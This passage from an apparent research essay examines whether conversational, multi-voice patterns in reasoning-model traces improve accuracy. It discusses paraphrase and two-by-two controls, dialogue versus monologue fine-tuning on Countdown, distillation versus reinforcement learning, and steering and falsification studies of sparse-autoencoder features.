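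Rewriting the traces with a stronger language model restored the students' accuracy, but lightly paraphrasing them by substituting words and reordering sentences did not. The stronger model was told to preserve every fact and calculation, so the restyled traces must still have contained most of what the students needed. But it was also told to remove irrelevant remarks, and the recovery could have come from that as much as from the plainer wording.

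### A two-by-two design

The paraphrase control measures the effect of wording but not how much the content was worth, and the reverse control has the opposite gap. An experimenter can combine them by preparing a dialogue and a monologue version of each trace, with the content intact or broken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's accuracy comes out as follows:

| | Content intact | Content broken |
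|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 60% | 35% |
| Monologue | 58% | 33% |

Then

content effect = ½ [(60 − 35) + (58 − 33)] = 25 points,

format effect = ½ [(60 − 58) + (35 − 33)] = 2 points,

interaction = (60 − 58) − (35 − 33) = 0 points.

An interaction of zero means that dialogue helps by the same amount whether or not the content is sound.

The style-only account predicts a content effect equal to the arithmetic's contribution to accuracy, with no format effect and no interaction. The useful-format account predicts that dialogue will help if the model continues writing after the edited text, because a cue works by prompting new checks. The interaction then depends on how the experimenter breaks the content. A planted slip gives the model an error to find, so dialogue should help more when the content is broken. For example, accuracy might be 60 percent with dialogue and 55 percent without it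 when the content is intact, and 45 and 33 percent when it is broken. The format effect would then be 8.5 points and the interaction −7. If the broken trace concerns a different puzzle, rechecking it will hardly help, and the interaction could be zero or positive.

As with simple rewording, robust perspectives and mere style would both produce the same pattern. The invented result of 25, 2 and 0 would therefore count against wording as a major influence, but it would not show whether the voices were robust perspectives or mere style. To tell these apart, the experimenter would have to break the content of one voice at a time and look for selective damage, as in the deletion experiment with the recalculator and the rule-keeper.

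A fifth condition with no trace is worth adding. If the model solves 33 percent of the problems unaided, the broken monologue neither helps nor hurts. If it solves 45 percent, the broken monologue is misleading it, and much of the 25-point content effect is harm from bad content rather than benefit from good content.

Detecting small effects also requires a large experiment. With 1,000 independent continuations per condition, the 95 percent margin of error is about 3 points for the format effect and 6 for the interaction. The 2-point format effect would be indistinguishable from zero, and an interaction of 5 points could easily go undetected. Using the same problems in every condition would narrow these margins.

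Lippmann and Yang varied the source and endings of their traces, and Valmeekam and colleagues varied the relevance of theirs, but neither team compared dialogue with monologue versions of the same traces.

### When a rewrite changes more than the wording

A capable rewriter may solve the problem itself and correct errors in the trace. The monologue would then score well because of the rewriter's reasoning. To guard against this, Lanham and colleagues did not show the rewriter the question. That protection is weaker for reasoning models because, as Lippmann and Yang found, their traces usually begin by restating the problem. The experimenter can also plant known errors in some traces and count how many survive the rewrite.

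Using a stronger model as the rewriter can also make the comparison harder to interpret. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) reports that solutions polished by a stronger model often made worse training data for small models than the small models' own solutions. The polishing could improve the logic but move the style away from what was easy for the small model to learn, and keeping the small model's natural style restored the benefit. A comparison that changes both logic and style could therefore show no difference because the two effects cancel out.

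A rewriter can also drop content, such as a check. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, the original reasoning is that being waves is the only similarity between light and sound, and that the answer is C. The paraphrase keeps the similarity but omits "only" and the choice of answer. In Countdown, a program could list the equations and verdicts in each version and reject any rewrite that is missing one from the original. For other tasks, a judge who doesn't know the purpose of the experiment could compare the two versions claim by claim.

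Even a faithful monologue may be unlike anything the model writes. Macar and colleagues found that inserted text tends to have less influence when the model would not have written it at that point, so a monologue could do worse because it is unfamiliar. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) faced a similar problem in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* when they prepared training traces with Gemini. They gave the target model one of its own traces as an example and had it rewrite each training trace in its own style, keeping the logic and the final answer. The same method could bring the monologues closer to the model's usual prose.

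The dialogue version needs rewriting too, so that both versions have gone through the same process. Another experiment by Bandarkar and colleagues shows why. They started a model's trace with a sentence giving a key name from the question in its original language, and used the same sentence without the name as a control. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose from 20.6 to 22.2 percent with the full sentence and to 21.2 percent with the control, so more than a third of the apparent benefit came from the wording around the name.

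The trace can also give away the answer. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the opening parts of each trace because the last steps almost always state the answer, and a model that reads it will repeat it however the trace is worded. In Countdown, the experimenter can cut both versions at the same step, before the first correct solution. It also helps to ask for an answer immediately after the cut. If the model is already right nearly every time, the wording can have little effect, and the cut should come earlier.

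## Where the dialogue format comes from and whether it helps learning

Rewriting a finished trace tests whether the wording affects a model that has already learned to reason. Dialogue might also help a model learn to reason in the first place. Kim and colleagues tested this by training small models on Countdown.

### Conversation without a reward for it

They began with Qwen-2.5-3B, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, and gave it 250 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward for each trace was

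R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format,

where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and format is 1 if the reasoning and the answer appear in the required blocks. Nothing in the reward depended on how the reasoning sounded. On 1,024 held-out puzzles, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent. The model judge's counts of question-answering and conflict also rose throughout training. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, and reconciliation barely changed.

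This pattern has a simpler explanation than a growing debate. The judge can count a failed sum as both question-answering and conflict, so a model that learns to make more attempts and state each result will score higher on both. Its reconciliation score will not rise, because a list of failed sums contains nothing to reconcile. Kim and colleagues also found that verification rose in step with question-answering, as expected if the judge counted many of the same lines in both categories.

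Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained the same model on the same game for the same number of steps in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, and the model reached about 60 percent. Around step 30, its answers became longer and more accurate. Later in training, it moved away from written verdicts such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried combinations without comment until one worked. So a model can learn to search with the help of written verdicts and later do without many of them.

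### Dialogue or monologue first

Kim and colleagues tested whether conversation speeds up learning by fine-tuning small models on either dialogues or single-voice solutions, then giving them all the same reinforcement learning. They had Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct generate 3,600 dialogues among two, three or four characters, each with a stated personality and expertise. They selected 600 that reached the right answer and used 500 of those for fine-tuning. For comparison, they generated correct single-voice solutions to the same problems.

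| Model and step of reinforcement learning | Dialogue first | Monologue first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

Kim and colleagues conclude in the main text that the dialogue-trained models also reach higher final accuracy, but their caption to the learning curves says that the two kinds of model eventually converge. For Qwen, the benefit therefore seems to be mainly higher accuracy early in training, which is useful but doesn't show that dialogue lets a model solve puzzles it would otherwise never learn to solve.

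The gap for Llama is larger, though part of it could be because training on monologues harmed the model. Gandhi and colleagues' Llama-3.2-3B reached about 30 percent after 250 steps without fine-tuning, whereas Kim and colleagues' monologue-trained version levelled off at 18 percent. This comparison is rough, because the two teams' runs may differ in other ways. Kim and colleagues also write that their models learned more slowly without fine-tuning, which counts against the idea that monologue training did harm, at least for the early steps.

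One experiment tested transfer by fine-tuning models on Countdown dialogues, this time written by GPT-4.1, and then training them to judge political claims. The models had to label 23,299 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact as true, half true or false. The dialogue-trained models improved faster at first than models without the fine-tuning. But there was no monologue condition, so practice at writing out reasoning in any format could have given the same advantage.

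### What else the dialogues contained

Kim and colleagues attribute the faster learning to conversational structure because the two training sets contained the same problems and correct answers. The reasoning differed, however, because the generating model received different instructions for each set. For the monologues, the instructions were only to reason step by step. For the dialogues, they were to write a realistic back-and-forth between distinct characters and avoid too much politeness, with a note that disagreements can help. A model that follows these instructions is likely to write more mistakes and corrections in the dialogues.

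One published pair shows the difference on a problem about two numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and least common multiple is 112. In the dialogue, the first speaker wrongly discards the factors 2 and 7, and the second speaker objects. The monologue accepts them immediately and has nothing to correct. In two other pairs, neither version contains a mistake, and the dialogue mostly divides the steps among the speakers.

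The monologues do contain some checks. In a Countdown example, the monologue goes straight to the solution and then verifies it. In the matching dialogue, the speakers first get 20, notice that the target is 32, and start to recalculate. This monologue doesn't show how to recover from a failed attempt, which a Countdown solver often has to do.

The Llama setup also makes the dialogue layout a less likely cause. For that model, Kim and colleagues merged the characters' reasoning into a single block to keep the dialogue and monologue sets comparable in length, yet it showed the largest reported gap between the two. The merged text could still contain objections and replies, however.

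A third training set could separate the effect of the conversational form from the effect of the corrections. An experimenter would create it by rewriting each dialogue as a monologue that keeps every failed attempt, objection and correction. Suppose the model trained on this set reached 36 percent at step 40, compared with 28 percent for ordinary monologues and 38 percent for dialogues. Eight points of the ten-point gap would then come from the content of the dialogues, and two from their conversational form.

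### Corrections without characters

Gandhi and colleagues' work suggests that much of the benefit could come from the content. To find out why reinforcement learning had helped Qwen so much more than Llama, they focused on verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B showed more of all four behaviours than Llama-3.2-3B. It even showed more than Llama-3.1-70B, which has over 20 times as many parameters.

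They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown traces with chosen combinations of these behaviours and fine-tuned the small models on them. After this fine-tuning, the same reinforcement learning brought Llama up to Qwen's level or beyond it. The traces had to include particular behaviours but didn't need characters or turns. A different model wrote Kim and colleagues' dialogues, so the sizes of the two improvements aren't directly comparable.

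Two control sets tested whether longer traces alone would help. One contained empty reasoning, and the other placeholder tokens that matched the length of the real traces. Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 percent with either set. Training on empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the useful behaviours. This shows that fine-tuning can suppress behaviours as well as teach them, although Kim and colleagues' monologues were far from empty.

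In another set, every trace displayed the intended behaviours but ended in a wrong solution. Llama learned just as well from these as from correct traces. Wrong endings had hurt Lippmann and Yang's smaller student models, but those models learned by imitation alone. Gandhi and colleagues then trained their models with reinforcement learning, which could reward correct answers and discourage wrong ones as long as the model had learned to keep searching.

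Kim and colleagues argue that their dialogues help because of the procedure they teach rather than because the initial reasoning is correct. The experiment with wrong solutions supports this view, but it gives no reason to think that the procedure has to be conversational.

### Dialogue as a way to organise work

*DialogueReason* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models a more explicit kind of dialogue, with defined agents, a setting and rules for interaction. Its test combines several unrelated questions in one prompt and measures accuracy as the share of individual questions the model answers correctly. Accuracy would therefore stay the same if combining the questions caused no difficulty.

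As the number of questions per prompt rose from one to ten, the accuracy of QwQ-32B, the monologue baseline, fell from 97.6 to 89.6 percent on MATH problems, from 65.9 to 45.7 percent on graduate-level science and from 74.4 to 26.7 percent on the AIME. In some traces the model kept switching between questions without finishing any of them. In others it answered only the first question or tried to reuse a method that didn't fit the next one. Shu and colleagues report that models trained to reason in dialogue outperformed monologue models on the more complex combinations of questions.

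Researchers use the word "monologue" loosely. Shu and colleagues use QwQ-32B as a baseline and treat its frequent use of "wait" as a sign that a single line of reasoning is losing coherence. The same model is one of the two that Kim and colleagues present as societies of thought, with an average of 5.3 conflicts per trace.

The advantage of explicit dialogue on this task might also come from better organisation. Giving each question its own agents or scene shows the model where to start and finish work on it. Numbered headings could do the same in a monologue. To attribute the advantage to dialogue itself, an experimenter would have to compare the dialogue model with a monologue model that received equal reinforcement learning and learned to handle each question under its own heading.

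### Who writes "wait"

Reflection in reasoning traces does not have to come from reinforcement learning. Qwen-2.5-3B showed early checking and backtracking, and Lee and colleagues found that their original pretrained model already used some of its attention heads to check results. But a model can check its work without sounding conversational, and a comparison of models built on Qwen2.5-32B separates checking from conversational style.

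Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, fine-tuned this pretrained model on R1's answers to 920 old AIME problems, including the wrong answers, which made up about 15 percent. They compared the result with three models that other teams had trained from the same pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone, using between 8,000 and 57,000 problems.

The distilled model frequently wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", as R1 does. In the main comparison, DAPO-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, almost never used such words. It wrote much like the original pretrained model, with numbered steps and occasional checks. The other two models trained by reinforcement learning showed similar patterns.

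Hu and colleagues then prevented the distilled model from writing the words that most distinguished it from DAPO-32B. The table shows accuracy on two tests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pretrained model | 16.8% | 34.9% |
| SimpleRL-32B, reinforcement learning alone | 27.3% | 48.4% |
| ORZ-32B, reinforcement learning alone | 41.9% | 57.7% |
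| DAPO-32B, reinforcement learning alone | 50.6% | 48.7% |
| Distilled model, words banned | 50.3% | 56.0% |
| Distilled model | 61.2% | 60.0% |

DAPO-32B gained almost 34 points on the AIME with hardly any conversational wording, so large improvements in reasoning don't require it. The distilled model did better still, but it learned R1's methods as well as its conversational style, and its AIME traces were about 75 percent longer than DAPO-32B's. The difference between the two models therefore doesn't measure how much the conversational style helps.

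The ban gives a more direct estimate. It lowered the distilled model's score by 11 points on the AIME and 4 on the science test, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that smaller distilled models depend more on such words. Changes of approach, as judged by GPT-4o, also fell from 7.9 to 4.4 per trace on the AIME. Some of the loss could come from awkward text, since the banned list included ordinary words such as "but" and "me". In one trace, the model got around the ban by writing the equivalent of "but wait a moment" in Chinese, so it had evidently learned more than a habit of producing one English word.

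Hu and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning alone increases conversation, but the different measures could explain much of the conflict. Hu and colleagues counted particular words, whereas Kim and colleagues' judge could classify a plainly worded attempt and the verdict on it as conversation. A model can therefore become more conversational by Kim and colleagues' measure while remaining impersonal by Hu and colleagues' word counts.

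R1-Zero is a harder case because it began to write "wait" more often without imitation training. Its pretrained model may already have written the word often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it. Suppose the model writes a group of 16 traces for each problem. If "wait" appears in one trace in a thousand, about 1.6 percent of the groups will contain it. If it appears in one trace in five, about 97 percent will. Hu and colleagues similarly observe that reinforcement learning did little to increase the use of words that were rare in the pretrained model.

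Even if a model uses the dialogue format before reinforcement learning, it may not have learned the format from human conversation, because its developers may already have trained it on machine-written reasoning traces, as Olmo 3's developers did.

### Tracing sentences to a teacher or student

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, developed a method for tracing the sentences of a distilled model. They let the model write a trace, and then measure how probable each sentence is for three models: the teacher, the student before distillation and the distilled model itself. Since longer sentences would otherwise look less probable, they use an average over the sentence's n tokens,

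p = exp[(1/n) Σ_k log p_k],

where p_k is the probability of token k given the preceding text. If all three models assign nearly equal probabilities, the sentence counts as shared. Otherwise, it counts as a teacher sentence if the teacher's probability exceeds the student's by more than a threshold, and as a student sentence if the reverse is true. The remaining sentences count as boosted, which usually means that distillation made them more probable although teacher and student rated them about equally.

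Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the distilled model gives "Wait, that leaves out the 25" a probability of 0.7. If the teacher gives it 0.6 and the original student gives it 0.1, it is a teacher sentence. If the original student had given it 0.5, it would be a boosted sentence, because the student was already likely to produce it.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to three distilled models on AIME and graduate-level science questions. On average, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70 percent of the output at each position in the trace. Distillation therefore seems to transfer the teacher's habits to new problems and strengthen habits the student already had. Strengthening existing habits was not always helpful. In LIMO-v2, boosted sentences were more common late in correct answers, but in two smaller models they were more common in wrong ones.

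Teacher sentences were most common near the start. Liu and colleagues think this is partly because the original student can't properly produce the marker that opens the reasoning, and partly because the teacher tends to begin by analysing the question and planning. The method could also contribute. When the original student evaluates a late sentence, its input includes all the earlier text, with any "waits" it contains. It may assign another "wait" a fairly high probability because there are already so many, so a habit that came from the teacher could look like the student's own.

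The method traces a sentence to a model, but the teacher model's habits also have earlier sources. R1's include the conversational examples its developers used for fine-tuning. Training-data attribution could trace a sentence back further by estimating how much individual training documents raised its probability. For a critic's objections, it would be useful to know whether the most influential documents were arguments between people, solutions in which a single author corrects a mistake, or traces written by another model.

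### Copied forms that work

The critic could help the model reason even if its style comes from human dialogue. People learn the layout of long multiplication by copying it, and the layout still helps them keep track of the digits. A model could similarly pick up "wait" from forum arguments and keep using it because a useful check tends to follow.

Gandhi and colleagues observed this kind of selection. After they trained Llama to imitate examples of all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards. All four had come from the same examples, so their origin can't explain why only two became stronger.

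But a behaviour that survives training isn't necessarily useful. When the researchers paired setting subgoals or working backwards with backtracking alone, the weaker behaviour persisted through training. A conversational style could likewise persist alongside checking.

Imitation alone provides less of this selection, because it trains the student to reproduce both filler and essential steps. In *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, distilled students matched their effort to a problem's difficulty less well than comparable models without this distillation. The correlation between trace length and the time people took was 0.34 for the students and 0.53 for the other models. The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer. Yet their average accuracy was higher, at 90.0 percent compared with 85.7, so even poorly targeted imitation may have brought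 some benefit. These figures don't measure how well the students used any particular objection.

### Pretraining without dialogue

A more direct test of imitation would change what a model reads before reinforcement learning. An experimenter would pretrain otherwise identical models on corpora with and without dialogue, then give them the same reinforcement learning. Because dialogue often contains disagreement and correction, the experiment should vary the two separately:

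| | Corrections kept | Corrections removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue kept | People discuss problems and correct mistakes | People discuss problems without correcting mistakes |
| Dialogue removed | Single authors make and correct mistakes | Single authors give direct explanations |

If dialogue helps only because it contains corrections, both models in the left-hand column should learn equally well, and better than those on the right. If the conversational form itself also helps, the model trained on dialogue with corrections should learn faster than the one trained on single authors' corrections. If dialogue affects only style, removing it should make the traces sound less conversational without affecting accuracy.

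If the dialogue format helped a model learn, that would not establish that the model contains separate perspectives, because the useful-format account also predicts this benefit. It would be more surprising if distinct voices developed in a model that had never read a conversation. Imitation of dialogue could not explain those voices, but the experimenter would still have to test whether they were functional perspectives.

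Gandhi and colleagues ran a related experiment on corrections. They used a language model to search a collection of mathematical web pages for the four behaviours and found that they were infrequent. From these pages they made two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the behaviours and the other with very few. The language model rewrote both sets in the same question, thought and answer format. Llama-3.2-3B responded to reinforcement learning about as well as Qwen after further pretraining on the rich set, but improved little after pretraining on the other.

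Both sets had the same format, so a dialogue layout is unlikely to explain the difference. But Llama had already completed its original pretraining, and had probably read plenty of dialogue, before the experiment added examples of checking. The experiment shows that a small amount of text can change how well a model learns to reason, but not what would happen if the model had never read any conversation.

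Removing dialogue from the original pretraining data would be difficult. Deleting the comment sections and forums that Wettig and colleagues identified would leave dialogue in novels and interviews, and would remove much of the text on topics that people mainly discuss in forums. Rewriting conversations as monologues would preserve more of the topics, but the rewriting model could introduce its own patterns. The experimenter would also have to exclude machine-written reasoning traces, which could reintroduce the conversational style.

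A version that needs less compute could extend Gandhi and colleagues' method by rewriting the same mathematical documents in all four ways and continuing the pretraining of a small model on each set. This would measure the effect of adding dialogue rather than removing it. Each condition would need several complete training runs, because testing one trained model on thousands of puzzles doesn't measure how much results vary between runs. If final accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, each condition would need about a dozen runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

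## Steering internal features linked to conversation

An experimenter can steer a finished model while it writes, which avoids the many training runs that pretraining experiments need. Kim and colleagues added one direction linked to conversational surprise to a small reasoning model's activations, and its accuracy on Countdown doubled. This is good evidence that the direction affects performance, but much weaker evidence of separate perspectives, because the direction changed many things at once.

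### Choosing the surprise feature

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, one of the models distilled from R1. Kim and colleagues applied their sparse autoencoder at layer 15, near the middle of the network. For each of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, they collected about 50 passages in which the feature was active. They then had a language model decide which passages were conversational. The share of conversational passages is the feature's conversation ratio.

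They kept features with a ratio above 50 percent that tended to activate within the first four tokens of a sentence. From these they chose feature 30939, which responds to words such as "Oh!". Gemini 2.5 Pro described it as a discourse marker for surprise, realisation or acknowledgment. They preferred it because research on human conversation links expressions of surprise to a shift between contrasting perspectives. Its ratio is 65.7 percent, in the 99th percentile, and it is active on only 0.016 percent of tokens.

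This procedure finds features that mark a moment in a conversation. Nothing in it tests for the persistence that a functional perspective requires.

### What steering changed

Kim and colleagues steered with this feature at every token the model wrote. They tried strengths from −15 to +15 but dropped the two extremes because they lowered accuracy. On 1,024 Countdown puzzles, the unsteered model solved 27.1 percent. Steering at +10 raised this to 54.8 percent, and steering at −10 lowered it to 23.8 percent.

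The model judge also counted behaviours in the traces. The table shows changes from the unsteered model, in instances per trace except in the first row. The four conversational counts are adjusted for trace length, and the last four are simple differences.

| Measure | Strength −10 | Strength +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −3.3 points | +27.7 points |
| Question-answering | −0.83 | +2.20 |
| Perspective shifts | −0.97 | +1.16 |
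| Conflict of perspectives | −1.35 | +1.06 |
| Reconciliation | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Verification | −2.30 | +5.82 |
| Backtracking | −1.14 | +0.88 |
| Setting subgoals | −0.17 | +0.62 |
| Working backwards | −0.35 | +0.81 |

Steering at −10 reduced conflict and backtracking by more than steering at +10 increased them, yet accuracy fell by only 3 points. If conflict between perspectives were driving the accuracy gain at +10, reducing conflict that much should have lowered accuracy more. However, the puzzles the unsteered model solves may be easy ones that need no conflict. Verification matches the pattern in accuracy better, since both rose much more at +10 than they fell at −10.

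### Comparison with random features

Any change to the activations might improve accuracy by disrupting an unhelpful pattern in the model's behavior, so Kim and colleagues also steered 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, each on 16 puzzles. Accuracy was 4.17 points higher with the conversational features than with the others (95 percent interval, 1.6 to 6.8). Feature 30939 raised accuracy much more than the average feature in either group.

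The comparison makes it unlikely that the gain came from disturbance alone. But the two random groups differed in more than how conversational their features were. A conversational feature had to have an above-average ratio and tend to activate near the start of a sentence, while the stated definition of the other group includes only a below-average ratio. Features that activate near the start of a sentence may help because they start new reasoning steps, whether or not those steps sound conversational.

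Sixteen puzzles are also too few to show how unusual feature 30939 is. If steering a feature left accuracy at 27.1 percent, the model would still solve nine or more of 16 puzzles about 1.3 percent of the time, so about four in 300 such features would appear to match feature 30939 by luck. Rerunning the best of the 600 random features on all 1,024 puzzles would show whether any of them match it.

### Debate or a longer search

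Kim and colleagues divided the gain in accuracy between a direct path, with a coefficient of 0.228, and an indirect path through verification and the other cognitive behaviours, with a coefficient of 0.066. The indirect path is about 22 percent of the total. They interpret the direct path as more effective exploration of possible solutions, but "direct" here only means that the effect doesn't pass through anything they measured. They don't describe adjusting the accuracy results for trace length, so the direct path could include the benefit of searching for longer.

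A modest increase in search would be enough. If each independent try succeeds 27.1 percent of the time, two and a half tries would succeed about 55 percent of the time. More search could also explain the rise in verification. Every failed sum followed by "not 75" counts as a check against the target, so the six additional checks may largely be six additional attempts.

The published traces for one puzzle, which requires making 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77, show the same pattern. Without steering, the model writes one formal paragraph, uses 2.5, 1.5 and 3, which it was not given, and answers incorrectly. With steering at +10, it writes a long, hesitant trace full of "wait" and "maybe", tries many combinations, arrives at (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) and checks it.

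The steered trace begins "Okay, so I have this problem where I need to". *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace that the same model wrote without steering, on a problem about coordinates, which begins with the same ten words. Steering may therefore have returned the model to the long style of reasoning it had learned from R1, which it was not using on this Countdown puzzle. Two traces are too few to establish this. If it is common, though, the model was doing little reasoning when it scored 27.1 percent without steering, and much of the doubling comes from restoring its usual performance.

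### A wider range of features

Kim and colleagues also looked for signs of diversity inside the network. They had a language model sort all 32,768 features by their descriptions, and it placed 5,455 under personality and 15,436 under expertise. With steering at +10, a trace activated about 316 more personality features and 391 more expertise features than an unsteered trace, after adjustment for length. Activity was also more evenly spread across the features in each group.

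The categories are broad and together cover nearly two thirds of all features. One of the personality features that became more active responds to informal expressions of confusion or frustration. A trace that says "Hmm, that's not the way" will activate such a feature because of its wording. Steering made the text more informal and more varied, and the features reflect that text. The features would suggest several personalities only if groups of them switched on and off together as the apparent speaker changed, and a total for the whole trace can't show whether that happened.

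### Gains from other reasoning features

Galichin and colleagues steered the same model at layer 19 with a different sparse autoencoder, which they trained partly on reasoning traces. They searched its 65,536 features for ones active around ten words expressing uncertainty, reflection or exploration. They judged 46 of the 200 top-scoring features interpretable as reasoning and steered each one on 500 MATH problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by as much as 4 points.

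They then tested the nine best features, and one that shortened traces, on three sets of problems. Seven of the ten brought fairly consistent improvements or a useful change in length. The table shows results for three of these features, giving accuracy by majority vote among four answers and average trace length in thousands of tokens.

| Feature steered | AIME 2024 | MATH, 500 problems | GPQA Diamond |
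|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |

These gains are far smaller than the one on Countdown, as expected if the model was already reasoning at length. They are also less certain than they look. The largest, 13.4 points on the AIME, amounts to four problems out of 30. The MATH gains partly reflect selection, because Galichin and colleagues chose the features by their results on the same 500 problems. They also compared steering only with no steering, without the random-feature control that Kim and colleagues included.

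Feature 61104 responds to expressions of uncertainty, and steering it raised accuracy on all three tests while making the traces slightly shorter. A longer search can't explain that, so if the gains are real, some features improve the reasoning in another way. Expressing doubt at the right moment may stop the model from pursuing a poor approach. If so, doubt would be improving a single line of reasoning, and no second reasoner would be needed to explain the gains.

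### What activates a reasoning feature

Steering measures how a feature's direction affects the output, but not what the feature responds to. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) study the latter in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*. They started with the common method for finding reasoning features, which compares activity on reasoning traces with activity on ordinary text, and took the 100 features with the largest difference for each combination of model, layer and set of traces.

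To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a candidate had to meet three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it does not respond to ordinary text merely because the text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
- **Semantic invariance:** it stays stable when a paraphrase changes the wording and keeps the logic.

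For the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into 64-token passages of ordinary text. Across 14 main combinations, between 45 and 90 percent of the candidate features became significantly more active. This threshold was fairly easy to meet, since a small effect sufficed and only each feature's best result across several ways of inserting words counted. When a large effect was required, the range was 23 to 66 percent.

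Ma and colleagues put 248 of the 364 features that resisted this test through a harder one, in which Gemini 3 Pro proposed an explanation of what each feature detects and wrote counterexamples over up to ten rounds. A false positive was text without reasoning that still activated the feature to more than half its previous maximum, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins "Okay, the biggest issue". A false negative was a paraphrase that kept the meaning of a reasoning passage but activated the feature to less than 5 percent of the maximum. None of the tested features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

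That standard is demanding, because a persistent adversary might find counterexamples for nearly any feature, even one for a concept that everyone agrees the network represents. Running the same procedure on a few such features would show how informative the score of zero in 248 is. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features. Information about reasoning may be spread over many features, or mixed with cues in the same one.

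### Why sparsity favours cue words

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this result. Suppose the activations during reasoning are

h = a·v₁ + b·g.

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", which is the same in every trace. The other part, g, is everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another, spread evenly over k − 1 further directions. An idealised autoencoder picks the feature activities z that minimise

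‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ|z_i|,

where the columns of W are the feature directions and λ sets the penalty for activity. If the directions are perpendicular, the solution moves every component towards zero by λ/2 and removes any component smaller than that. The cue is one large component and mostly survives. The rest is many small components, and the expected squared size of what remains of them is at most

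b² √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

If a = b = 1, both parts start out equally large. With λ = 0.5 and 100 varying directions, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The other components each have a typical size of 0.1, well under the cut-off of 0.25, and at most 1.4 percent of their combined squared size remains. The autoencoder therefore keeps the word but loses nearly all of the accompanying reasoning.

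The conclusion depends on the reasoning being spread so thinly, and some parts of it may not be. Lee and colleagues could tell from a simple direction whether their small Countdown model had just reached a solution, and a sparse autoencoder might retain a direction like that.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Ma and colleagues did not test feature 30939. For DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, they used layer 19 and the 65,536-feature autoencoder from Galichin and colleagues. Their closest match to the Countdown experiment used the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B at layer 16, with a 32,768-feature autoencoder from the same Llama Scope collection. In that setup, 83 percent of candidates responded to inserted words for one set of traces and 67 percent for the other, and none of the 37 features given the harder test passed. They also selected features linked to reasoning, whereas Kim and colleagues selected features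 linked to conversation, so feature 30939 might never have been a candidate.

The feature would probably fail the second criterion anyway, because it is described as a discourse marker. The accuracy result still holds, since a feature that detects only a word can have a large effect when amplified. Ma and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a feature for "wait". Amplifying it makes the model write "Wait, I should double-check", and the model then finds an error because it has learned to continue that way after such words. The feature itself contains no information about what to check or how. This example applies the useful-format account to activations, and it fits the Countdown experiment well.

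The separate-perspectives account fits the steering result less well. If the voices were separate, damaging or boosting one should change only some behaviours, but boosting feature 30939 raised all eight that the judge counted, along with both kinds of diversity. The method was also poorly suited to finding a separate perspective, because Kim and colleagues added the same vector at every token, during both the proposer's lines and the critic's.

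Ma and colleagues ran their own small steering test on three top-ranked features in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent, depending on the feature. On the AIME, accuracy fell for two features and stayed the same for the third. They describe the effects as minimal changes or degradations, but a 24-point loss is large. They tried only one strength, so weaker steering might still help. The results do show that amplifying a feature associated with reasoning text doesn't necessarily improve accuracy.

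### How reliable steering is in general

Broader tests give mixed results. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, measured whether steering could bring a chosen concept into a model's answers while keeping them fluent and relevant. Prompting worked best, fine-tuning came next, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that sparse autoencoders did poorly partly because their features were poorly labeled. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts and tuned the steering strength for each one. Steering then worked almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight kind of fine-tuning, but still not as well as prompting.

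Neither study measured accuracy on reasoning problems, so they don't cast doubt on the 27.7-point gain. They do suggest comparing steering feature 30939 with a prompt that asks the model to take its time and try many combinations, since the prompt might do as well or better.

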